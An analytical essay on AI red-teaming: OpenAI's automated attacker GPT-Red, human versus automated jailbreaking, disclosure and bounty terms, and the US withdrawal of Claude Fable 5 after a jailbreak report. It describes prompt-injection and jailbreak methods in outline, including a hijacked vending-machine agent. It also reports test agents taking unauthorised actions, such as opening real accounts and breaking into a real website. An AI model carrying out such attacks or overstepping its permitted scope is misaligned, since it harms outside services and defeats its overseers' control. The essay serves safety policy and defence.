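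Each round starts with an ordinary task for a defender model, such as searching the web or editing code. The training system picks one place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as a web page or an email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as stealing data. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result. When it submits a final version, automatic checks reject any attack that changes something a real outsider couldn't control. The defender then carries on with its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one only if it resists the attack and finishes the original task, so refusing to do anything earns it no reward. Training then makes the rewarded behaviour more likely in both models.

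Early attackers trained against a single defender settled on a small set of tricks. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many models, so that it had to look for each one's weaknesses. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much compute as the same stage of training for a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally.

GPT-Red also worked outside the laboratory, against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red could first practise on a simulation. It then made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

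### Was the comparison with people fair?

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes a test in a copy of the late-2025 contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans, but the two worked under very different conditions.

| Condition | Contestants | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Free choice of 13 models; GPT-5.1 joined late and received the fewest attempts | GPT-5.1 in every scenario |
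| Preparation | Anything from none to years of practice | Long training against other OpenAI models |
| Feedback | The agent's response, and a verdict on submission | The agent's full run and verdicts from judge models, often with the probabilities of its words |
| Incentive | A share of $40,000 across all models | A reward in training for each valid success |

OpenAI didn't match the hours either, and it isn't obvious how anyone would compare a contestant's evening with a program's computing time.

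The 13% is probably an average over individual human attacks, not the share of scenarios they broke. In the original contest, Opus 4.5 had the smallest share of broken scenarios, at 13 of 37, or 35%, so contestants must have broken at least that share of the scenarios they tried on GPT-5.1. If each human attack had an independent 13% chance of success, 13 attacks on the same scenario would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.87^13, which is also about 84%. In practice, people would need more attacks to reach that rate because scenarios differ in difficulty, but the result still depends heavily on the number of tries.

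Some of GPT-Red's advantage also comes from being able to practise on the target. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote one attack without practice. It did much better when it could test and revise its attacks, and GPT-Red did better still. The clearest evidence that GPT-Red's special training helps comes from a separate test on ten data-theft tasks, where both models had the same tools. They did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-Red kept solving harder ones after GPT-5.5 stopped making progress.

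An earlier comparison favoured people. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a contest with more than 500 participants and compared their results with those of an automated search on 29 prompt-injection scenarios. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of scenarios with up to 800 tries at each. This count favours the participants, because only one of them has to succeed in each scenario. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

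*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found the opposite order on a set of security challenges. Purely automated approaches solved 76.9%, mixed ones 63.1% and manual ones 47.6%. But the participants chose their own methods, and those who automated their attacks may have been more skilled.

GPT-Red is very probably better at prompt injection than a typical contestant, and OpenAI can rerun it at any time. Nobody has tested it against an expert team with the same access and time. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red hasn't considered. There is some evidence for this. OpenAI presents as novel a class of attack that an early version of GPT-Red found, but contestants were already using something very similar in the spring of 2025.

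### Does GPT-Red's result extend to misuse safeguards?

All of OpenAI's published results for GPT-Red concern prompt injection, so the 84% doesn't show that it could get weapons advice out of a model. Its training did include attempts to get past refusals, but Wallace and colleagues say it had less practice with these and with attacks spread over several messages. The tests also left out the surrounding safeguards, such as classifiers and account bans.

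Training an attacker may also be harder for misuse than for prompt injection. In many prompt-injection scenarios, a program can check whether the agent sent the data or changed the price. For a request about a virus, the training system needs a judge to rate how harmful the answer is. OpenAI uses scoring instructions that compare the answer with the worst possible one. If the judge mistakes confident nonsense for real help, the attacker will learn to produce nonsense. Nasr and colleagues warn that automated judges can be manipulated in this way, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

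AISI's technique for generating universal jailbreaks shows that automation can work against misuse safeguards. But AISI's experts designed that technique, and OpenAI's search on GPT-5.6 missed what those experts found. On this evidence, experts using automation are the strongest attackers of misuse safeguards, and it has not yet been shown that a model can replace them.

### Why a jailbreaker can't judge the danger alone

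A good jailbreaker can tell when a model has stopped refusing, but it takes a biologist or a security professional to judge whether the answer is dangerous. If a model writes two equally fluent laboratory protocols and one contains an error that would ruin the experiment, someone without training would count both as successes. They may also dismiss a short, dry reply about a failed experiment as harmless, even though the reply solves the one problem that had held up the project.

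The expert also has to know what was already available, because a correct answer found in any textbook gives an attacker little uplift (help beyond existing tools and information). The expert may notice that an answer skips the hardest step, or that only someone with years of practice could follow it.

Security professionals can sometimes check an answer by running the exploit on an isolated computer. Biologists can't make a pathogen to test whether instructions work, so they have to rely more on judgement. Even in cybersecurity, running the code doesn't settle how much a flaw matters. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes ARTEMIS, an AI agent that searched a computer network for flaws. On one system it reported some minor configuration faults, moved on, and missed a far more serious flaw that could have let an attacker run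 commands there. The best human testers were more likely to investigate further after finding one flaw, and people also raised fewer false alarms. ARTEMIS cost only $18.21 an hour, so it could still be a useful assistant.

Experts are too scarce to read every answer. If a campaign produces 2,000 apparent successes and each takes 15 minutes to assess, reading them all would take 500 hours. A random sample of 100 would take 25 hours and estimate the share of truly dangerous answers to within about ten percentage points. But if ten of the 2,000 answers are catastrophic, the sample has about a 60% chance of missing all of them. Experts should therefore also read the answers that an automatic judge rates as most serious, but estimate the overall share from the random sample alone.

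It also helps to involve the experts before the attack. A jailbreaker who doesn't know biology may spend a week extracting an answer that no biologist would worry about. If biologists write the questions for the jailbreakers, a successful attack is much more likely to reveal a real risk.

### Which combination suits which purpose?

A small expert team with deep access and its own automated tools is the best choice for finding new flaws, judging mainly by AISI's record on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. An open contest is a good addition because it brings in people no company would have thought to hire. AI attackers can then produce variations on what people find and try them in thousands of settings. Chouldechova and colleagues also consider manual work critical for discovering new kinds of attack. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reviews studies in which automation covered more ground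 but lacked the context to recognise real harm.

Estimating robustness requires consistent testing more than original attacks. An AI attacker with a fixed number of attempts can test every model in the same way, which a crowd can't. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, 28.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a particular defence, and 43.7% succeeded with it. The defence may have made the model easier to attack, but it's at least as likely that the two versions attracted different people or different amounts of effort. Developers can train against a fixed AI attacker, so a robustness estimate should also include an attacker that the developer hasn't trained against and an expert team that records its hours.

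To confirm a fix, the developer should first replay the original attack and close variants of it. Passing this test is necessary, but it is weak evidence that the fix will stop new attacks. When OpenAI replayed the human attacks from the late-2025 contest against GPT-5.6, none truly succeeded, but GPT-Red, which could write new attacks in the same scenarios, still succeeded in just under 4% of attempts. Nasr and colleagues found a far larger gap for 12 published defences. Most had reported attack success rates near zero in tests with fixed or weak attacks, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded against most of them more than 90% of the time. The developer should therefore tell the people who found the original flaw exactly how the fix works and let them attack again. It should also rerun harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would pass every replay.

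Judging harm is the one purpose for which extra jailbreakers or AI attackers add little. Subject experts should write the questions and grade the answers, ideally without knowing whether each answer came from a jailbroken model or one without safeguards. An AI judge can screen the answers first, as long as the experts also check some of those it dismissed.

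## Who should choose the testers, and what may they publish?

Skilled testers do the public little good if the developer can keep them away from the real product or keep their findings secret. A red team's independence depends on who picked the testers, who pays them, who sets the scope, who grades the findings, who may publish, and whether the testers saw the system customers will use.

AISI does better on some of these than on others. The British government funds it, so it doesn't need OpenAI's business, and it publishes its own results. But OpenAI decides which versions of a model AISI sees, and AISI couldn't verify the final fix for the jailbreak it found in GPT-5.5. The four private organisations that found no qualifying jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra worked to OpenAI's criteria, and the public knows the result because OpenAI reported it.

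An expert panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on risk assessment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C+, Meta got a D+, xAI got a D-, and DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai got an F. Three of the six indicators behind these grades concern outside scrutiny and three concern the companies' own tests, so the grades don't measure external testing alone.

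The panel's comments are more informative than the letter grades. The panel says almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay their outside testers, and other companies disclosed little about whether testers are free to publish. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't cover Fable 5 or GPT-5.6.

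### Where can an outsider report a jailbreak?

Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. In August 2026, they argued that people who find a dangerous jailbreak often have nowhere safe to report it. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability-reporting programmes.

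Google's reason is that such problems take long-term work across several disciplines to fix, and it relies on the feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe, but can't explain the method that produced it, and gets no acknowledgement. SpaceXAI gives an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

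Meta's position is less clear. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on reporting jailbreaks. The two accounts may describe different programmes.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to the terms of existing routes. Researchers in the biology programmes of OpenAI and Anthropic sign NDAs with no end date. If a jailbreak also works on another company's model, the researcher may not be free to warn that company. The developer itself then grades the finding, often by a rubric the researcher can't see, and has a reason to grade low because developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing.

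The researcher has the opposite incentive, because a higher grade brings more money and a better reputation. There is therefore a case for an outside grader even if every developer is honest. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, would also probably gain work if outside testers had a larger role, but OpenAI is one of its clients, and testers don't usually criticise their clients' terms for commercial advantage. Gleave reports that developers dispute the severity of FAR.AI's findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards, even though FAR.AI has contacts at many of them.

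Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that some companies ignore reports for fear of being sued, since a written record of a known flaw could help a victim prove negligence. That motive is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that it explains any particular company's silence. Outsiders can't tell whether a company is avoiding legal risk or has too few staff to answer reports.

### Anthropic's two sets of rules

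Anthropic runs a closed programme for biology and an open one for cyber. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* sets out the biology terms as of May 2026. Anthropic started the cyber programme after the US government's order against Fable 5, inviting security researchers to report jailbreaks of the model through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. The table also includes OpenAI's biology programme for comparison.

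| | Anthropic, biology | Anthropic, cyber | OpenAI, biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Anyone | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts |
| Top reward | $35,000 | None | $50,000 |
| Scope | Universal jailbreaks that answer a confidential set of questions | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Universal jailbreaks that pass a fixed biology challenge |
| Who grades | Anthropic, with an internal rubric | Anthropic, which has published a draft severity scale | OpenAI |
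| What testers may publish | That the programme exists and that they took part | Their findings, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic | Very little, because the NDA for GPT-5.5 covered all findings |

The closed programme is better than the open one in some respects, because Anthropic pays participants for results and gives them free access to a copy of its latest model with the classifiers that customers face. A cyber researcher in the open programme gets no money but can warn other developers about a jailbreak and eventually publish it.

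Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the cyber channel because of government pressure, not because cyber jailbreaks are less dangerous. The timing supports them. There is a reasonable case for more secrecy in biology, because a leaked answer could help someone make a weapon, and no software patch can stop a biological virus. That is a reason to hide the prompts and answers, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's testers need permission even to reveal that a universal jailbreak once existed and that the company has fixed it.

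The two authors overstate one point when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere to safely report a weapons-related jailbreak to developers. In May 2025, Anthropic began accepting reports of universal biology jailbreaks that people had found on public platforms. As of January 2026, Anthropic invited people on its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page to submit ones they had identified themselves, although it promised neither a reward nor a reply there.

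Even without an NDA, a company can keep a good deal of control over what researchers publish. In one of its HackerOne policies, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to tell anyone else about a flaw until it gives written permission. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* also let a company switch off disclosure for a whole programme, so that researchers can't publish even the reports the company rejected as unimportant.

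### Have the terms changed since August 2026?

On 9 July, shortly before the essay appeared, OpenAI made its temporary GPT-5.5 biology bounty permanent and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. The new reward equals about 420 hours' pay at the rate AISI's best-paid experts receive. But a bounty hunter who fails may get nothing, so someone with a one-in-ten chance of winning should expect about 42 hours' pay on average.

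Participants in the permanent programme still need OpenAI's approval and must sign an NDA. For the earlier bounty, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) at least set a clear test for the main prize. A single prompt had to get answers to all five of OpenAI's biology questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI could award smaller prizes at its discretion.

In November, OpenAI raised its rewards for ordinary software flaws. The maximum is now $172,000, including bonuses, for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That is more than three times the reward for a universal biology jailbreak. OpenAI also has a public bounty for safety problems, but at its launch in March 2026 it accepted prompt injections and excluded jailbreaks.

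Anthropic's open channel for Fable 5 was still running in November. None of these later changes loosened an NDA or gave researchers a new public route for jailbreaks.

### What would better terms look like?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is necessary. They would let an NDA cover harmful answers and complete prompts, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed. Researchers could also report a jailbreak to governments and to any other developer whose models it affects.

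They want developers to publish their grading rubrics in enough detail for a biologist or security expert to judge whether a finding qualifies. A researcher who disagreed with the grade could ideally appeal to an independent expert. If the company overruled that expert, its leaders would have to sign off, and it would count the case in its published statistics. Reporting channels would stay open all year and cover both cyber and weapons. OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology programmes are now open all year, but only to people they accept.

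Transluce, an independent evaluator, already has a similar *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which treats a universal jailbreak like a serious software flaw. Transluce tells the developer first and generally publishes within 60 days, unless the two agree on a longer period because the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem. It may warn other developers in the meantime. It also withholds details that would mainly help attackers, especially for models that nobody can patch. However, the policy exempts tests under a binding NDA, so a developer can still prevent publication by requiring one in exchange for special access.

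Anthropic sets itself even shorter deadlines when it finds flaws in other people's software. It aims to share the details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch comes out. Its own biology testers have no such date for sharing what they find.

Software disclosure deadlines need some adjustment for jailbreaks. A developer can update a closed model for all its users at once, while a software company has to wait for customers to install a patch, which is a reason for a shorter delay. But a fix may block one jailbreak and leave similar ones working, as AISI found repeatedly with GPT-5.6. If testers had to wait for a complete fix, they might never publish. They can avoid this problem by publishing a summary on a fixed date and holding back the prompts for longer.

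Testers can publish a lot without revealing their prompts. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to explain why they built a test, which risks it covers and where its results apply. According to AISI's summary of the proposal, evaluators would withhold dangerous data and insights into jailbreaks. Safeguard testers could fairly safely publish the hours they spent, the version they attacked, the number of successes and how long a fix took.

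### How would a clearing house work?

Suppose a jailbreak works on models from four companies. A researcher reports it to one of them under a strict NDA, and that company blocks it within a week. The other three don't know about it, so anyone who discovers it independently can still use it on their models.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearing house to prevent this. Researchers would send their findings to an independent organisation, which would verify their identities and have outside specialists grade the findings. It would warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the developers a limited period to fix the flaw. Afterwards it would help the researchers publish and pay them a bounty funded by the developers. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took. The fix times would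 be especially useful for judging the danger of shared jailbreaks.

Their model is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled software flaws this way since 1988. No single company can suppress a finding there indefinitely.

Some systems for reporting AI flaws already exist. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 of them and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd had seven fields, while the longest form, from the research organisation MITRE, had 53. Researchers preferred short forms, but developers needed to know the exact model, version and product to reproduce a flaw. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that a researcher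 who wanted to warn a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in forms.

FLARE-AI is a free tool that replaces these forms with one. After a few questions about the type of problem, it shows only the fields that apply, six of which are compulsory. The tool suggests which developers, security bodies and incident databases should receive the report, and the researcher makes the final choice. One possible recipient is CERT/CC's own system, VINCE, where, according to Carnegie Mellon University, experts review reports and, if they think it justified, arrange disclosure with the affected companies.

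When FLARE-AI launched in July 2026, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It can get a finding to the right people, but it doesn't grade findings or pay for them, and a developer can ignore the reports it receives. A biology jailbreak sent to a dozen inboxes could also leak from any of them, so a clearing house would need much better security than an ordinary reporting form.

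It would also need a way to handle junk reports. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty programme because of a flood of AI-generated submissions (Arntz, 2026, *Google pauses open source bug bounty program after rise in AI submissions*). *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) adds that the poorly researched reports make real flaws harder to find. The problem could be worse for jailbreak reports, because many would need a subject expert to check them. This is a good reason to check who is submitting, but not to make them sign away the right to publish.

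### Protecting researchers from lawsuits and bans

To find a jailbreak, a researcher has to ask for things that the developer's terms of use prohibit. Software companies often offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow stated rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that such promises may not cover jailbreaks, because many companies exclude jailbreaks from the programmes the promises apply to.

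*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presents a call by 34 experts in law, security, policy and machine learning for better protection of independent researchers, along with standard reports and a "Disclosure Coordination Center". Stanford HAI, a research institute, describes the centre as a sort of public clearing house for known flaws and developers' work on them. The argument for the centre is that flaws often transfer between models with similar training data or designs.

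HackerOne also supports stronger legal protection, as Cohen and Sherrets explain in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. Its support is unsurprising because its business depends on outside researchers.

A promise not to sue wouldn't be enough to protect researchers, because account monitoring can't easily distinguish them from criminals and may get them banned. Developers could register researchers in advance and exempt their accounts from bans, as Anthropic in effect does by giving its bounty participants a separate version of the model. Registration would also make it harder for criminals to claim afterward that an attack was research.

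Transluce uses its policy to put some pressure on developers. It may give no advance warning to a company that offers researchers no safe harbour or has a record of retaliating against them.

### What can go wrong with outside testing?

A published jailbreak is useful to attackers until the developer blocks it. A skilled attacker can learn where to look from even a vague description. Some delay before publication is therefore sensible, and neither Barton-Cooper and Gleave nor Transluce argues against it.

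Deep access is also risky. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases of AI agents exceeding the permitted scope of outside cyber tests. AISI had given agents internet access to download tools, and had turned off the cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do. It identified 19 events in which agents took unauthorised actions, two of them by GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another company's models. Sol, for example, opened accounts with real outside services. AISI contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it, but the evaluation had already been running for three days.

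The other case involved Irregular, a private company that tests models for OpenAI. Its test environment should have been offline, but a configuration error connected it to the internet. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real website, and the model broke into the site. OpenAI said it would review how it and outside testers agree on scope, internet access and reduced safeguards.

These incidents are good evidence that testers who receive powerful models without safeguards need strict isolation and monitoring. They are much weaker evidence against safeguard testing by outsiders in general, because a researcher who attacks the finished product through an ordinary account has no more access than any customer. They also don't support restrictions on publication, since neither incident involved what testers were allowed to publish.

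Outside testers can have interests of their own. Amazon, whose report on a jailbreak preceded the withdrawal of Fable 5, has invested in Anthropic and also develops competing models. Readers need to know about such connections, and someone else should reproduce the result, though the tester may still be right and a rival has good reason to look hard for flaws. In its survey, the Future of Life Institute now asks companies about evaluators' financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependence on the developer.

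Government testers face few commercial pressures, but they do face political ones. The US government can be a developer's customer, regulator and tester at the same time. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract as a result. A few months later, the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5. These events show why a company might doubt that a government would treat its test results neutrally, though they don't prove that politics influenced the suspension. A published method and a second opinion would therefore help both sides.

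### Who should appoint the testers?

Most developers now choose their own testers. This is quick, and the company knows which parts of a new model need attention. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supply missing expertise "where appropriate". In practice, the developer decides when an outside assessment is appropriate. A testing company that depends on repeat business also has a reason not to embarrass its client, even if nobody asks it to hold back.

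Another possibility is to let developers hire only accredited testers. AEF-1, a standard from an association of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, including a published disclosure policy. Accreditation can show that a tester is competent, but it doesn't prevent a developer from hiding a bad result. For example, Scale AI became an approved evaluator under an agreement with CAISI's predecessor, but developers who used it could choose whether to share their results with the government.

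Developers can pay for testing without choosing the testers. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that AI companies pay for independent assessments through a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. A tester could then criticise one company without losing its income. The fund would need managers who don't work for the developers, because otherwise the companies could choose lenient testers together.

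Government institutes may know about threats that private testers don't. They have largely depended on developers' cooperation for early access to models, but that access can improve suddenly after a crisis. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised selected government partners earlier access to its most capable future models, according to Quartz (2026).

Nobody has given the same model to testers appointed in these different ways, so we don't know which arrangement finds the most weaknesses. AISI's record is impressive, but its skill and deep access may explain that record better than its independence does. The main argument for outside appointment is that it makes the results easier to believe. For the most dangerous capabilities, the best arrangement is probably to require developers by law to use an accredited tester they don't choose alone, and to give that tester the right to publish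 a summary after a fixed time. Developers could still hire other testers as well.

### What do EU and US rules require?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, but doesn't itself require them to use outside testers. Developers can sign the accompanying Code of Practice to help demonstrate compliance. Signatories agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or they searched early and found nobody suitable.

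The code also contains a limited safe harbour. Signatories agree not to retaliate against outside evaluators who follow certain rules, and not to delay publication for more than 30 business days unless publishing would materially increase the risk. These terms are close to what Barton-Cooper and Gleave want, and the exception could easily cover a working biology jailbreak. But the code protects evaluators the company has given access to, and gives companies some discretion over who qualifies.

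American states mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires a large developer that releases a new frontier model to summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 contain matching provisions. A developer that used no outside testers can comply by reporting that it used none. Illinois also requires independent audits. The Future of Life Institute's panel welcomed them but warned that they could become a box-ticking exercise. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own safety framework even if nobody tries to jailbreak the model.

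By late 2026, Congress had not passed a general requirement for outside testing. The federal government could still act on a test result, and it used an export-control directive to have Fable 5 suspended within days of its release.

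## Why was Claude Fable 5 withdrawn after one jailbreak report?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. Officials had seen a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed some of the model's safeguards. The government feared that hostile states could do the same and use the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic replied that the researchers had only got the model to do routine defensive work, which weaker models would do without a jailbreak.

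### What testers had found by launch day

ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* quotes the company's launch statement that an outside bug bounty "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". Outside red-teaming organisations had also found none by then. The bounty hours came from the public contest on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, but CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* described them as testing of Fable 5 itself. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a larger total of "thousands of hours", which also counts work by the US government, AISI, private organisations and the company's own teams.

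The system card reports mixed results from smaller outside teams. Trajectory Labs got Opus 4.8, behind Fable-style safeguards, to exploit a flaw in Firefox. It needed five days to adapt an approach it had developed on an earlier version of the safeguards to the launch version. It spent about five more days on AISI's automated jailbreaking technique, which produced some single answers but no universal jailbreak. 10a Labs tried for about 20 hours to get ransomware written and failed. An unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on the final safeguards, and Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests.

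AISI's partial jailbreak was the most worrying result, because its testers were still trying to extend it to complete malicious tasks when the model went on sale. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand only "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". The launch evidence therefore supported only the claim that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, and gave no reason to expect a first week without successful jailbreaks.

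### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* relies largely on unnamed people on both sides for its account of what happened next. The table combines that account with Anthropic's. All times are US Eastern.

| When | What happened | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| Before 9 June | Anthropic told the government several times about the planned release, and the government didn't object | A source close to Anthropic |
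| Thursday 11 June, evening | Amazon called officials to share its report | Sources familiar with the events |
| Early Friday 12 June | Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model | A government official |
| Friday, 1 pm | The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the threat | A source at Anthropic |
| Friday, 5:21 pm | Anthropic received the export-control order | Anthropic |
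| Friday, about 10 pm | Users lost access to Fable 5 | Axios |

At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, so the government may have had more information than Amazon's report. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers use Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal account that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The officials decided to cut off access, and President Trump approved. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, didn't confirm that it had tested the model. It said only that governments often ask its advice about security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

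The order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

### What did Amazon's researchers get from the model?

Anthropic showed the report privately to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems. The researchers then asked for what she considers ordinary defensive work, and took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing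 patches. She told the Washington Examiner that the report discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code.

The scripts could be developed into proofs of concept, short programs that demonstrate how to exploit a flaw. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, thinks this alarmed the White House. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he explains that a proof of concept can give hackers a blueprint but also helps defenders understand what to fix. By his account, only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack.

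On 12 June, Anthropic described the results as a small number of minor vulnerabilities that were already known. In a post on 30 June, it added that, in one case, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. By then, Anthropic had tried the same tasks on other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

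This is good evidence that the output in Amazon's report gave attackers almost no uplift. It is much weaker evidence about what else the technique could have unlocked, because getting Fable 5 to do a task that Haiku can also do doesn't show whether the technique unlocks abilities that only a Mythos-level model has.

A better test would use a task that separates the strong model from the weaker ones, such as Anthropic's Firefox exploit test, at which Mythos 5 usually succeeds and Opus 4.8 rarely does. If Amazon's technique had brought Fable 5 close to Mythos 5's score, the government would have been right to worry. Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as minor would be much more convincing if the classifiers had still blocked nearly every attempt. Anthropic's post doesn't report a test of this kind.

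### Did the technique only reach the safety margin?

Anthropic's main explanation for Amazon's success is that the technique reached only the safety margin of probably harmless requests.

Suppose a classifier gives every request a danger score from 0 to 100. Clearly harmful requests score 70 or more, and ambiguous ones, which could help with attack or defence, score 40 to 69. A developer could block both with a cutoff of 40. Anthropic's approach is like choosing a lower cutoff, say 20, which also blocks the probably harmless requests that score 20 to 39.

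If an attacker's disguise lowers every score by 15 points, requests that used to score 20 to 34 get through. An ambiguous request that scored 40 drops to 25 and a harmful one that scored 70 drops to 55, so the classifier still blocks both. With a cutoff of 40, the same disguise would let through ambiguous requests that used to score up to 54. The margin therefore protects against disguises, although actual disguises won't lower every score by the same amount.

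A wide margin also produces more jailbreak reports, because testers have more harmless things to unlock. An attack success rate that counts every blocked request equally would make the safeguards look worse for being cautious.

The problem is that Anthropic decides where the margin ends. Its post calls Amazon's result a borderline case involving only routine defensive work, but it also gives finding security vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request, the category above the margin. Amazon's technique got the model to identify vulnerabilities. Anthropic can reasonably reply that these were simple and known, but an official reading Amazon's report on a Thursday night would have had only Anthropic's word for that.

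### The government's case

The government made most of its case through unnamed officials, and Anthropic says the order gave no details of the security concern. According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model within days, foreign adversaries could too. An official told Axios that the government didn't see other companies' models as national security threats because they didn't surpass Mythos's level. Models at or above that level would have to go through the administration first, so that it could prepare its own defences.

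This partly answers Anthropic's argument that weaker models could do the same things. The officials were worried about a much stronger model whose safeguards had just failed to block something. AISI's tests support the officials on how capable the model was without safeguards. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, and AISI judged it able to attack small, weakly defended networks once it had initial access.

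Anthropic had also spent months warning that the model was dangerous. When it introduced Mythos, the company argued that the model was too dangerous to release broadly (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*). Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, said that Anthropic had itself made the legal case for the order by describing its product as a munition.

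A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and had shown a "lack of seriousness". According to the source, the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

Part of this charge is well supported. According to both sides, Fable 5 was still running when the letter arrived, almost three hours after the 90-minute deadline. AISI's unfinished attack was also a reason to take a new report seriously. A voluntary pause of a few days would have meant some lost revenue and embarrassment for Anthropic, but it would have given everyone time to find out how far the technique reached. It is less clear whether Anthropic knew enough on Friday to see this. Officials describe hours of discussion, while the company says it had received only verbal evidence.

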